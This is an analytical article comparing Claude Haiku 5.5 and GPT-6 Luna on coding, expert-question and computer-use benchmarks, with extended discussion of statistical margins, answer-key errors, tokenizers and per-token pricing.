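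The version of Terminal-Bench matters a great deal. Vals AI, a testing firm, stopped running *Terminal-Bench 2.0* on new models in June 2026 because scores had saturated. Results in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) show that scores on version 2.1 soon saturated too. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, and SWE-2 and SWE-1.7 are its own models.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
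|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5% | 7.6% |

SWE-2 comes first on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but gets less than half of Astra's score on version 4, so a high score on the older version is a poor predictor of the score on the newer one. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna, the predecessor of GPT-6 Luna, at 84.3%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra, the tier above it. SWE-1.7 was only three points lower on version 2.1 but scored 7.6% on version 4.

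Compared with these figures, 39.2% is a strong score for a model at Haiku's price. It is two points higher than the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the top tier of OpenAI's previous generation, but that lead means little because the choice of harness alone can produce a difference of that size. On version 2.1, for example, R&D World lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.9% in OpenAI's figures and 82.7% in the harness that Anthropic used. Haiku's score is also nearly four times the 10.3% that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) gives for Sonnet 5, which has twenty times Haiku's list price.

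量子位 and 雷峰网 quote only Claude models' scores from the Terminal-Bench row of Anthropic's table. If Luna has a score there, it must be below Haiku's 39.2%, since 量子位 reports that Haiku wins every row. The size of the gap would matter because the benchmark may have few tasks. Version 4.1 has 66, and if version 4.0 has about as many, each task is worth about 1.5 points and a six-point lead would be a difference of four tasks.

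### Why Sonnet is so far ahead on the command line

Haiku 5.5's score is 86% of Sonnet 5.5's on OSWorld but only 56% on Terminal-Bench. 雷峰网 attributes the difference to command-line work, which requires planning and keeping track of what has already changed on the machine. That is probably part of the reason, but OSWorld tasks also run to hundreds of actions, so task length can't fully explain the difference.

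Some of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Anthropic's OSWorld figures almost certainly include partial credit, while Terminal-Bench tasks are pass or fail, so an agent that nearly finishes a task can get most of the credit on OSWorld but none on Terminal-Bench. Sonnet's lead on OSWorld might also look wider if Anthropic published the share of tasks each model finished.

Pass-or-fail scoring also magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose every task takes 50 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. A model then has to get each step right 99.3% of the time to pass 70.6% of the tasks, and 98.1% of the time to pass 39.2%. On a ten-step job, the same two models would succeed 93% and 83% of the time. Real tasks vary in length and agents often recover from mistakes, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a model can be nearly as good as Sonnet on short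 jobs and much worse on long ones.

Anthropic's advice fits this pattern. According to 雷峰网, the launch material recommends Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 for complex agentic coding, and Haiku 5.5 for clearly scoped subtasks. 量子位 says Haiku 5.5 suits work that is already broken into parts and has clear acceptance criteria.

### FrontierCode and the maintainer's verdict

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and would have rejected many that passed SWE-bench's automated tests.

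Cognition built FrontierCode to measure the maintainer's standard directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria and spent over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an older programming test, so the model has to work out more of what the maintainer wants.

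Ordinary tests check that the new code works and that the old code still does. The grading also covers the tests the model writes, which must fail on the original code because a test that passes before the repair can't detect the fault. Other criteria limit which files the model may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model reviews style and design. Another model adjusts the reference tests when a correct solution uses different function names.

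The maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, meaning they would reject a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it earns weighted credit for each criterion it meets, including minor ones such as readability.

One task shows how strict this can be. A C++ project needs a new function that prints warnings, and the model has to use it wherever the program issues one. The maintainer had made this requirement a blocker. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for only the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. A user would see the same text, but if a developer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would end up there.

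### Luna's score

Anthropic's launch figures use the main set of FrontierCode 1.1, which contains the 100 hardest tasks. Version 1.1 gives a score of zero to any run that looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Luna's score comes from Cognition's own leaderboard, which LLM Reference, a benchmark-tracking site, copied in *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* two days before Haiku 5.5's release. Haiku's score in the table below comes from Anthropic's launch. Claude Code, also in the table, is Anthropic's coding tool.

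| Model | Effort level | Harness | FrontierCode 1.1, main set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | Claude Code | 54.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Xhigh | Claude Code | 52.1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | | | 46.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Max | Codex | 42.4% |

This result is better evidence about Luna than the OSWorld row. Cognition, not Anthropic, ran the test, and it used OpenAI's own coding tool. Cognition runs each model five times at every effort level and reports the level with the best average, so a weak effort setting can't explain Luna's lower score. Cognition probably tested Haiku 5.5 as well, because the Sonnet 5.5 score in Anthropic's table matches the one on Cognition's leaderboard.

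The lead is only four points, and 100 tasks is a small sample. If the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the standard error of the average difference is 3 points, so a four-point lead could easily be chance. Haiku 5.5 is probably the better of the two at this kind of work, but not by much.

The effort column shows that Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Fable 5.1 all did best at medium effort. Higher settings cost more and did not raise their scores. Haiku 5.5's best setting on FrontierCode may not be max either.

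Luna's FrontierCode score also allows a rough guess at its missing Terminal-Bench score. The models closest to it in Cognition's September results were SWE-1.7, at 42.0% on FrontierCode, and Kimi K3, at 44.2%. They scored 7.6% and 21.5% on Terminal-Bench 4, far below Haiku 5.5's 39.2%. But OpenAI's models tend to do better on Terminal-Bench than their FrontierCode scores suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol was half a point behind Grok 4.6 on FrontierCode and 17 points ahead of it on Terminal-Bench. Luna could therefore be much closer to Haiku 5.5 than SWE-1.7 and Kimi K3 are.

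### Opus 5.5 with Haiku 5.5 as its helper

Cognition also ran Devin with Opus 5.5 in charge and Haiku 5.5 assisting, the role Anthropic recommends for it. The pair scored 66.2% on FrontierCode, which 量子位 reports was higher than either model's score alone.

Cognition used a system called Devin Fusion, in which a main agent and a cheaper "sidekick" run in parallel and each keeps its own record of the work throughout, according to eesel AI's *Devin Fusion*. 量子位 calls Haiku a subagent here, but an ordinary subagent often starts with a blank conversation and a single job. Aleinikov recommends that simpler arrangement for Opus and Haiku, so a team that follows his advice shouldn't expect to reproduce Cognition's result.

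The 66.2% score is 11.6 points higher than the score for Opus 5.5 alone in the table above, but the true gain could be much smaller because neither 量子位 nor 雷峰网 specifies whether the result covers the 100 hardest tasks or all 150. It almost certainly comes from version 1.1, since Cognition didn't release version 2.0 until 27 October. On the original version of FrontierCode, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the harder set and 51.8% on the full one, a difference of 17.5 points, which is larger than the apparent gain from adding Haiku.

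The harnesses also differ. Opus 5.5 scored its 54.6% in Claude Code, while the pair ran in Devin, which may suit these tasks better. Cognition would need to run Opus 5.5 alone in Devin on the same tasks to measure Haiku's contribution, and rerun the pair with Luna as the helper to compare Haiku with Luna. 量子位 and 雷峰网 report neither run. Cognition's result is good evidence that a strong model can make use of Haiku 5.5, but Luna might have done the job just as well, since the two perform similarly when they work alone.

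Cognition reported that the pairing reduced cost and delay. 雷峰网 notes that the launch material doesn't break down the calls, tokens or costs, so the size of the saving is unknown. Haiku's list price is one-fortieth of Opus 5.5's on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. If Haiku did the work that accounted for 30% of Opus's tokens, and used no more tokens than Opus would have, the bill would fall by about 29%. Luna has the same list price, so it would offer the same saving under the same assumptions.

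Haiku has one advantage as an assistant to other Claude models that is unrelated to its coding. According to Aleinikov, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 can read Haiku 5.5's reasoning on Anthropic's own platform and Google Cloud. If a job is too hard for Haiku, Opus can take over the conversation without losing Haiku's reasoning.

Cognition has an interest in the 66.2% result, since it wrote the benchmark and sells the product it tested. It also used Devin to look for ways to cheat the grading while designing the tasks. Lu and colleagues say Cognition has no current plans to publish the tasks. Keeping them private makes it harder for other developers' models to memorise the answers, but outsiders can't simply repeat the experiment.

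### Harder tests after the launch

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced the version in Anthropic's table less than three weeks after Haiku 5.5 came out. It adds security repairs and performance improvements, and the grading is stricter. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1.

Scores fell unevenly. Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% to 45.5%. Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder 1.0 had all scored 47% to 48% on version 1.1, about a point above Haiku 5.5, and they fell to between 24% and 29%. If Haiku 5.5 fell as far as those three, it would score little more than half of what Opus did, compared with 85% on version 1.1. Haiku 5.5 may have nearly matched Sonnet 5.5 on version 1.1 largely because the tasks were smaller, which would also be consistent with its weaker result on Terminal-Bench.

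Version 2.0 also provides the most useful evidence so far on whether Haiku or Luna is the better buy for coding. Cognition plots each model's score against its average cost per attempt, and both models fall at the low-cost end of the Pareto frontier, where no other model is both cheaper and better. Neither is therefore the better choice at every budget, and if Haiku 5.5 still outscores Luna, it must also cost more per attempt at the settings that put the two on the frontier.

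Artificial Analysis now runs its own version of FrontierCode 2.0, so developers no longer have to rely on Cognition alone for results. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* gives equal weight to FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and a set of technical questions about code. The firm runs each task three times and also publishes the average cost and time per task. The index covers 65 models, but its scores can't be compared with Haiku 5.5's launch figures because it uses newer versions of both programming benchmarks in Anthropic's table.

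## Expert questions, tested on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions with short, checkable answers. Without tools, Haiku 5.5 answers 45.9% correctly, compared with 10.2% for Haiku 4.5. With tools such as web search and code, Haiku 5.5 answers 57.4% correctly. It almost certainly also beats Luna on HLE, and with this many questions, a lead of about three points would be too large to attribute to chance.

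### How the exam works

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created HLE because older tests had become too easy. Models already scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, when *Humanity’s Last Exam* (2025) introduced HLE. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool, according to Epoch AI.

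*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on a different reasoning test, explains that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam tried the questions on leading models before expert reviewers saw them. They kept questions that the models got wrong, so early scores were bound to be low. By February 2026, the best model on the public leaderboard had reached about 38%, a figure that Anthropic's cheapest model passed eight months later.

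*ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, breaks down the 2,158 questions that don't include an image. Mathematics makes up 45% of them, and computer science and biology or medicine about 10% each. About 24% are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. If every multiple-choice question had five options, a model that guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score about 5%, not far below Haiku 4.5's 10.2%.

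HLE also has separate scores for eight subject areas, but a buyer shouldn't use them to pick a model for chemistry or law. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, gave the text-only multiple-choice questions to 29 models and fitted this standard formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

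Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A single general ability accounted for most of the pattern in the answers. The subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns, so a model that did well in one subject generally did well in the others. Sharma and colleagues warn that these questions may not separate the strongest models well.

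Of the benchmarks in Anthropic's table, HLE probably matters least to a typical Haiku customer, since tasks like sorting support tickets don't require graduate mathematics. A good exam score also doesn't mean that a model can do research. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 command-line research tasks, Haiku 5.5 scores 20% at max effort and GPT-6 Astra scores 63%, according to Artificial Analysis.

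### Luna and the six tests

Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model and halves Sonnet 5.5 cache*, counts six tests on which Haiku 5.5 and Luna both have a score, with Haiku ahead on all six. The count matches the two office-work tests, OSWorld, Terminal-Bench, FrontierCode and HLE, if HLE counts once. If so, Luna must have an HLE score below Haiku's 45.9% without tools or below its 57.4% with them. Riley doesn't give Luna's HLE score or Sonnet 5.5's.

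The same article does give Luna's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 16.4% against Haiku's 39.2%. The benchmark has 66 tasks, so the gap is about 15 tasks, roughly three times the standard error if each model tried each task once. Luna therefore comes close to Haiku in programming only on FrontierCode. On longer command-line jobs, it is as far behind as it is in computer use. Its score falls between those of SWE-1.7 and Kimi K3, as its FrontierCode result suggested.

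### What tools add, and what they can leak

Tools raise Haiku 5.5's score by 11.5 points, a net gain of about 290 questions. That is equal to about a fifth of the number it misses without tools. Code helps with long calculations, and search helps with obscure facts.

Search may help a small model more than a large one. On HLE-Diamond, a revised version of the exam, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on reasoning questions, but only 58% and 50% on knowledge questions. A small model probably has even more trouble than these largest models recalling the facts that the knowledge questions test.

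But a search tool can also find the exam itself, because the questions and answers are public and people discuss them online. A model that searches for an unusual phrase from a question could find a page with the official answer and score higher without any expertise.

According to Scale AI, the organisers addressed part of this problem by using search-enabled models from OpenAI and Perplexity to look for questions that a web search could answer. People then checked the suspicious ones by hand, removed any whose answers were easy to find, and replaced some of them from a backup pool. This guards against questions whose answers were already online, but it can't stop someone from posting a copy of the exam later.

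A tester can block the known copies, read the logs for visits to any others, and give no credit for answers from those visits. FrontierCode 1.1 has a similar rule for runs that look up a solution. Without such measures, part of the 11.5 points could come from leaked answers. If two models have different search tools, the with-tools row also partly compares the tools.

The 45.9% is the better number for comparing Haiku with Luna, but it could also be inflated. Both models came out more than a year and a half after the exam, so their training text could contain copies of it.

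### How big a lead would rule out chance?

A score on 2,500 questions estimates how a model would do on all similar questions experts could have written. Its standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For Haiku 5.5 without tools, it is √(0.459 × 0.541 / 2,500), or 1.0 percentage point, so the 95% interval is about 44% to 48%.

For the gap between two models, what matters is how often only one of them is right. If d is the share of questions that exactly one model answers correctly and g is the gap between their scores, then:

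standard error of the gap = √((d − g²) / n)

If two models score near 50% and their successes are unrelated, they would split on about half the questions. In practice, both models tend to get the easier questions right, which lowers d and makes a small gap more meaningful. The table gives the lead needed to fall outside the 95% margin when the models' successes are unrelated and when the models split on a quarter of the questions.

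| Version of the exam | Questions | Lead needed, unrelated successes | Lead needed, split on 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HLE | 2,500 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
| Text-only HLE | 2,158 | 3.0 points | 2.1 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 4.4 points | 3.1 points |

Haiku's lead is statistically significant if Luna scored 43% or less on the full exam without tools, or about 54.6% or less with tools. A four-point lead would be well outside the margin of error here, though it could easily be luck on FrontierCode, which has 100 tasks.

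Haiku wins the Humanity's Last Exam row in Anthropic's table, but its lead could be as small as a tenth of a point, which is two or three questions. Its leads of more than 20 points on OSWorld and Terminal-Bench make such a narrow win seem unlikely, but its small lead on FrontierCode shows that the gap varies a lot from test to test.

This calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of exam questions, not for a difference in effort level between the two models, which could easily move a score by more than three points.

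### Wrong answers in the answer key

The organisers' difficulty check tends to concentrate mistakes. When a question has a wrong answer key, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, so the question passes the check. Suppose experts submit 100 questions, five of them with wrong keys, and the models solve 70% of the sound ones. About 28 sound questions remain along with all five faulty ones, raising the error rate from 5% to about 15%. The expert reviewers then have to catch these errors in questions at the edge of their own knowledge.

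*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason, checked 99 text-only physics questions with exact answers. In 16 of them, the official answer was wrong or physically impossible, a rate close to the one in that made-up example. With a sample of 99, the rate for similar physics questions could be anywhere from about 10% to 25%. The rate in mathematics, which has far more questions, may well be different.

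Other physics questions had more than one defensible answer. One uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of loading cycles it survives. Answering it requires assuming a maximum number of cycles. The official answer is based on 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, and a model that picks it gets no credit even if its reasoning is sound.

How much does this matter for Haiku and Luna? If a share f of the keys is wrong and neither model ever matches a wrong key, both scores shrink by the same proportion:

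reported score = (1 − f) × score on sound questions

If f is 16%, Haiku's 45.9% would correspond to 54.6% on the sound questions, and a reported lead of five points would correspond to about six. Mistakes of this kind shrink the reported lead, so they can't be the reason for it.

That reassurance depends on the flaws affecting both models equally. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a project that checks and revises the exam, notes that people who compare overall HLE scores usually assume this. The flaws could favour one model if it tends to read ambiguous questions as their writers did, or if it has memorised the published answer key. Memorising the key is the only dependable way to get credit when the official answer is wrong, so a model that matches many of the wrong answers has probably seen them.

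Still, faulty answer keys would have to favour Haiku heavily to produce a lead of three points, which is 75 questions. If 16% of the whole exam, or 400 questions, were faulty, Haiku would have to match the wrong key on 75 more of them than Luna, a difference of 19 percentage points. Ordinary differences in convention are unlikely to cause a gap that large, though it could arise if one model had memorised answers on a large scale and the other had not.

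### HLE-Diamond

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI responded to the exam's flaws with HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. They cleaned and refined the original questions with help from research communities. Artificial Analysis switched its Intelligence Index to HLE-Diamond on 27 October 2026.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model gets one attempt at each question, without tools, and must give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. GPT-5.6 Luna then checks whether the answer matches the official one. This means an OpenAI model grades OpenAI's competitors, but it has much less room for favouritism than the judges on GDPval-AA because it only has to recognise equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and 1/2.

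Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%. The Artificial Analysis announcement also lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 37% but gives no score for Haiku 5.5 or Luna. Haiku's 45.9% can't be compared with these figures because the revised exam has different questions, and 272 of the 1,000 include an image, whereas Artificial Analysis used only text questions in its earlier HLE tests.

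HLE-Diamond should measure a model's knowledge more accurately, but it is worse at separating two models with similar scores. Removing a 16% error rate would widen a true gap by a factor of about 1.2, while cutting the exam from 2,500 questions to 1,000 widens the margin of error by a factor of about 1.6. If Haiku leads Luna by only three or four points, a single run of HLE-Diamond could fail to detect the difference.

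## Price per token and the size of the bill

Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna cost the same per token on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. On longer prompts, Haiku's price rises fivefold. Luna's price stays the same up to 272,000 tokens, then doubles for input and rises by half for output. A 150,000-token prompt costs about 8 cents on Haiku and 1.6 cents on Luna. Willison thinks Luna looks like a much better deal for prompts above 100,000 tokens.

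*Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's launch table, which has no score for Luna on Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic's figures therefore don't show which model is better at expert questions. Riley's count of six tests on which Haiku beat Luna seemed to include that exam, but the sixth test is Chartography, a visual reasoning test on which Haiku scored 46.4% and Luna 29.1%.

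### List prices

The prices below are in dollars per million tokens and come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's price list. A cache write stores input for reuse, and the cache write column shows the price of the cheapest kind.

| Model and prompt length | Input | Output | Cache read | Cache write | Batch input/output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.125 | $0.05/$0.25 |
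| Haiku 5.5, over 100,000 | $0.50 | $2.50 | $0.05 | $0.625 | $0.25/$1.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna, up to 272,000 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.125 | $0.05/$0.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna, over 272,000 | $0.20 | $0.75 | $0.02 | $0.25 | $0.10/$0.375 |
| Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $0.10 | $1.25 | $0.50/$2.50 |

The prompt here means all the input in one request, including instructions, documents, tool definitions and the conversation so far. When a Haiku prompt passes 100,000 tokens, Anthropic charges the higher price for the entire request, not just the excess. OpenAI does the same for GPT-6 Astra prompts above 272,000 tokens. Luna has the same price multipliers as Astra, so it almost certainly works that way too.

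The cost therefore jumps at each threshold. With 2,000 tokens of output, a 100,000-token prompt on Haiku costs 1.1 cents, and one more input token raises that to 5.5 cents. At Luna's threshold, one more input token raises the cost from 2.8 cents to 5.6 cents.

Aleinikov points out that Haiku 5.5 is the only current Claude model with such a threshold. Its list price is a twentieth of Sonnet 5.5's below 100,000 tokens and a quarter of Sonnet 5.5's above that.

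The batch prices are for work that can wait, such as classifying a month of support tickets overnight. OpenAI has since added discounts for background requests. *Flagship models*, an OpenAI price list published after GPT-6.2's release in mid-November, lists Luna at 30% off with a two-hour completion window and 40% off with an eight-hour one. It's unclear whether OpenAI still offers the 50% batch discount as well.

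The standard prices are probably still current in early December 2026. Anthropic's product page listed both Haiku tiers on 23 November. Willison's *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (2026) includes a 10 November post that lists both Luna tiers.

### Three requests compared

The table gives the cost of three requests, each with 2,000 tokens of output.

| Prompt length | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Haiku's cost relative to Luna's |
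|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 tokens | $0.009 | $0.009 | Same |
| 150,000 tokens | $0.080 | $0.016 | 5 times |
| 300,000 tokens | $0.155 | $0.062 | 2.5 times |

For the 150,000-token prompt, Haiku's input costs $0.075 (0.15 million tokens at $0.50) and its output $0.005. Luna's input costs $0.015 and its output $0.001. A company that sends 10,000 such requests a month would pay $800 for Haiku and $160 for Luna.

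These figures assume that both models count the same number of tokens in the same text and that both write 2,000 tokens, including reasoning. The second assumption matters little for the long prompts, where input makes up most of the bill, but much more for short ones. If a customer's question is 500 tokens long and the model writes 500, output is 83% of the cost, so a model that reasons for twice as long costs almost twice as much, even at the same price per token.

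### Why long agent jobs cost more on Haiku

An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. Caching makes this affordable, because the provider charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it has recently processed. But on Haiku, cached text still counts towards the 100,000-token limit, so caching can't keep a long conversation in the cheaper tier.

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the prompt, including the previous step's output, and produces 500 tokens of output. The agent reads the rest of the prompt from the cache. The prompt reaches 100,000 tokens at step 50 and 200,000 at step 100.

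| Model | First 50 steps | Last 50 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.05 | $0.50 | $0.55 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $0.75 | $1.25 | $1.99 |

Haiku's last 50 steps cost ten times as much as its first 50. The longer history doubles the cost, as it does for Luna, and the higher price per token then multiplies that by five.

Sonnet costs only 3.6 times as much as Haiku for this job, although its list price on short prompts is twenty times Haiku's. On the day it released Haiku 5.5, Anthropic halved Sonnet's cache-read price to $0.10, which is twice Haiku's cache-read price for long prompts. For an agent with a long history, the relative difference in cost is therefore much smaller than the difference in list prices.

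An agent can avoid most of the extra cost by summarizing its history shortly before it reaches 100,000 tokens. Writing a 5,000-token summary costs about a quarter of a cent, and reading the cached history costs another tenth of a cent. The summary may omit something the agent needs later.

Long histories may also help explain why Haiku's OSWorld tasks at max effort cost more than expected from the price cut, because every screenshot adds input.

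The caches also last for different lengths of time. Haiku's cheapest cache write lasts five minutes, and each read renews it. A one-hour write costs $0.20 per million tokens. On a more recent OpenAI price list, Luna's cheapest write costs $0.125 and lasts 30 minutes, and a 12-hour write costs $0.25. If a customer takes ten minutes to answer a support agent that uses the cheapest write, Luna can still read the conversation from the cache, but Haiku has to process it again.

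### Charges on top of tokens

At these prices, extras such as web search can cost more than the tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, or one cent per search. That is slightly more than the cost of the whole 80,000-token request in the earlier table, and the search results also count as input tokens.

Tool definitions also take up space in the prompt. Anthropic's current computer-use tools add about 4,500 tokens to a request, and its browser tools add about 6,600. Caching reduces the cost of these tokens, but they still count towards Haiku's limit. For an agent that only has to click one button, the definitions could easily be longer than the rest of the prompt.

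Anthropic also runs a hosted service for agents, Claude Managed Agents, which costs $0.08 per hour of running time plus the cost of tokens. The hourly fee would buy 800,000 Haiku input tokens at the lower price. Both companies charge 10% more to keep processing in a chosen region, which for Anthropic means the United States.

Some charges apply to only one of the models. OpenAI offers Luna in a fast mode at twice the standard price, while Anthropic has no fast mode for Haiku. According to its enterprise rate card, OpenAI waives the long-prompt surcharge for people who use Codex while signed in to ChatGPT.

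### The new tokenizer

Haiku 5.5 uses a newer tokenizer than Haiku 4.5, the one Anthropic's larger models have used since Claude 4.7. According to Anthropic's documentation, it produces about 30% more tokens for the same text. Willison measured about 25% more on one long prompt and called it a hidden price increase. The increase depends on the text, so the two figures are compatible.

For short prompts, the price per token is 90% lower on Haiku 5.5 than on Haiku 4.5. With 30% more tokens for the same text, a job that cost $1.00 on Haiku 4.5 costs 13 cents on Haiku 5.5, a cut of 87%.

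With the new tokenizer, shorter texts also reach the threshold. A prompt of 100,000 tokens on Haiku 5.5 would have been only about 77,000 tokens on Haiku 4.5. Near that point, the difference between the two estimates can change the cost substantially. On Haiku 4.5, a request with a 78,000-token document and a 2,000-token answer cost $0.088. If the token count rises by 25% on Haiku 5.5, the prompt has 97,500 tokens and the request costs $0.011, a saving of 87.5%. If it rises by 30%, the prompt has 101,400 tokens and the request costs $0.057, a saving of 35%.

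Both estimates compare Haiku 5.5 with its predecessor, so neither shows how its token counts compare with Luna's. If the same text came to 20% more tokens on Haiku than on Luna, a short prompt would cost 20% more on Haiku despite the identical list price. Near the threshold, the difference could be much larger. If Haiku's count were 30% higher, a text of 80,000 Luna tokens would be 104,000 tokens on Haiku, and the request would cost $0.059 instead of $0.009.

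Buyers can compare how the two models count tokens in their own text by sending a few typical documents to both and checking the input token counts in the responses. Real documents are useful here because code, tables and languages other than English can split into tokens differently from ordinary English prose.

### Does Haiku 5.5 really cost 75% less?

In its launch announcement, Anthropic estimated that Haiku 5.5 costs on average around 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5. Aleinikov reports that this figure includes the effect of the new tokenizer.

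The list price fell by 90% for prompts within the new limit and by 50% for longer ones, so the average saving depends on the mix. Let s be the share of old spending that went on prompts within the limit, and t the factor by which token counts rise. Then:

new bill / old bill = t × (0.1s + 0.5(1 − s))

If the model uses 30% more tokens, s must be about 77% for the saving to be 75%. With Willison's figure of 25% more tokens, s must be 75%. Both shares are plausible for a model used mostly for short, repetitive jobs.

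Few customers will save exactly 75%, though. With 30% more tokens, savings range from 35% for someone who sends only long prompts to 87% for someone who sends only short ones.

Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*, also reports that, according to the company, prompts of up to 100,000 tokens made up about 90% of earlier requests. That is a share of requests, not spending, and long requests cost more. For both figures to fit the formula, the average long request must have cost only about 2.7 times as much as the average short one.

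Caching could explain why that ratio seems low, given that a long prompt has at least 77,000 old tokens and many short ones have only a few thousand. Many long prompts are probably late steps in an agent's work, where most of the input comes from the cache at a tenth of the price. If long requests had cost ten times as much as short ones, they would have made up 53% of spending, and the average saving would have been about 60%.

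Anthropic might also have averaged the savings per request rather than comparing total bills. With 90% of requests saving 87% and the rest saving 35%, the average would be 82%. The company's 75% lies between the results of the two methods, so it's a reasonable estimate.

The formula assumes that answers stay the same length, which may not hold because Haiku 5.5 reasons by default. For example, a job with 2,000 input tokens, 200 output tokens and no reasoning would cost $0.0030 on Haiku 4.5. The same text would cost $0.0004 on Haiku 5.5 without reasoning, but 1,000 reasoning tokens would raise that to $0.0009 and cut the saving from 87% to 70%. About 5,200 reasoning tokens would eliminate the saving, much as the extra tokens did on GDPval-AA at max effort.

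### Splitting long prompts

Anthropic prices each request separately, so a customer can avoid the higher rate by splitting a long document. Aleinikov calculates that splitting a 150,000-token document into two parts makes it about 4.7 times cheaper to summarise. The earlier example gives the same ratio, since one request costs $0.080 and two requests of 75,000 tokens cost $0.017 in total, with 2,000 tokens of output per request.

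A third request to merge the two summaries adds about $0.0014, for a total of $0.018. Luna can process the whole document in one request for $0.016, so splitting the document brings Haiku's cost close to Luna's but not below it.

Splitting a text does little harm when each part can be processed on its own. A model that extracts invoice numbers or sorts customer comments doesn't need the whole file at once. The parts can overlap by a few pages so that no split cuts an item in half, and 5,000 tokens of overlap cost a twentieth of a cent.

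Splitting a document is riskier when the answer depends on passages that are far apart. In a contract, for example, the first half might define "affiliate" and the second half might limit what the company owes to affiliates. A model given only the second half would lack the definition. Two passages at random places in a document fall in different halves 50% of the time and in different quarters 75% of the time. Merging the summaries helps only if each one happens to include the relevant detail.

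One way around this is to divide the document into quarters and send every pair of quarters, so that any two passages appear together in at least one request. A 150,000-token document then takes six requests of 75,000 tokens each and costs $0.051 before merging. This is still cheaper than sending the whole document to Haiku, but more than three times Luna's price for a single request.

For this kind of work, it's usually simpler to count the tokens first and send anything over Haiku's limit to Luna. Haiku would have to be noticeably better at reading long documents to justify the surcharge, and Anthropic's launch table doesn't include a separate test of that.

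## Independent measurements of score, cost per task and speed

Haiku 5.5 scores 36 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at max effort and costs an average of $0.41 per task. On the firm's index for coding agents, Haiku leads GPT-6 Luna 37 to 31. Luna probably costs less per task, so LeMagIT's complaint about Haiku's performance for the price is likely right for hard jobs at max effort. Haiku produces more than 200 tokens a second, but at max effort it can write so much that an answer takes minutes.

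### How Artificial Analysis builds the index

Version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis released on 27 October 2026, is a weighted average of scores on nine benchmarks. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the weight. Most of the scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), an article about a rival small model. The last column shows each score multiplied by its weight.

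| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | Haiku 5.5, max effort | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects | 15% | 1574 (Elo) | 8.1 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Jobs in business software | 5% | | |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning about professional documents | 5% | 20.8% | 1.0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Programming | 15% | 34.9% | 5.2 |
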